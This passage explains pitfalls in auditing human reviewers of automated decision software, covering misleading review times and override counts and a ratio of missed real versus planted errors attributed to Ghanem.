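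Review times and override counts can both mislead. A reviewer can leave a file open during lunch, so a long review time doesn't prove that anyone read it. Ghanem considers that a person who never overrides a system with known errors is not reviewing at all, but this rule works only after enough cases. If the software is wrong once in 200 decisions, a perfect reviewer has a 61% chance of finding nothing to override in the first 100 cases. After 600 cases, that chance is only 5%, and a reviewer with no overrides needs to explain why.

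Planted errors can mislead too, if they are easier to spot than the system's own. Ghanem suggests a ratio that would expose this:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{share of the system's own errors that reviewers miss}}{\text{share of planted errors that reviewers miss}}$$

A value of 1 means that reviewers catch planted errors and the system's own errors equally well. If they miss 20% of planted errors but 60% of the system's own, *ρ* is 3, and an inspector who looked only at the planted errors would expect only a third as many mistakes to get through as actually do. This can happen when the reviewer and the software rely on the same bad record, such as an out-of-date income figure, while the planted errors contradict something else in the file. Measuring the miss rate for the system's own errors therefore requires an audit of real cases, using records that the software didn't have.
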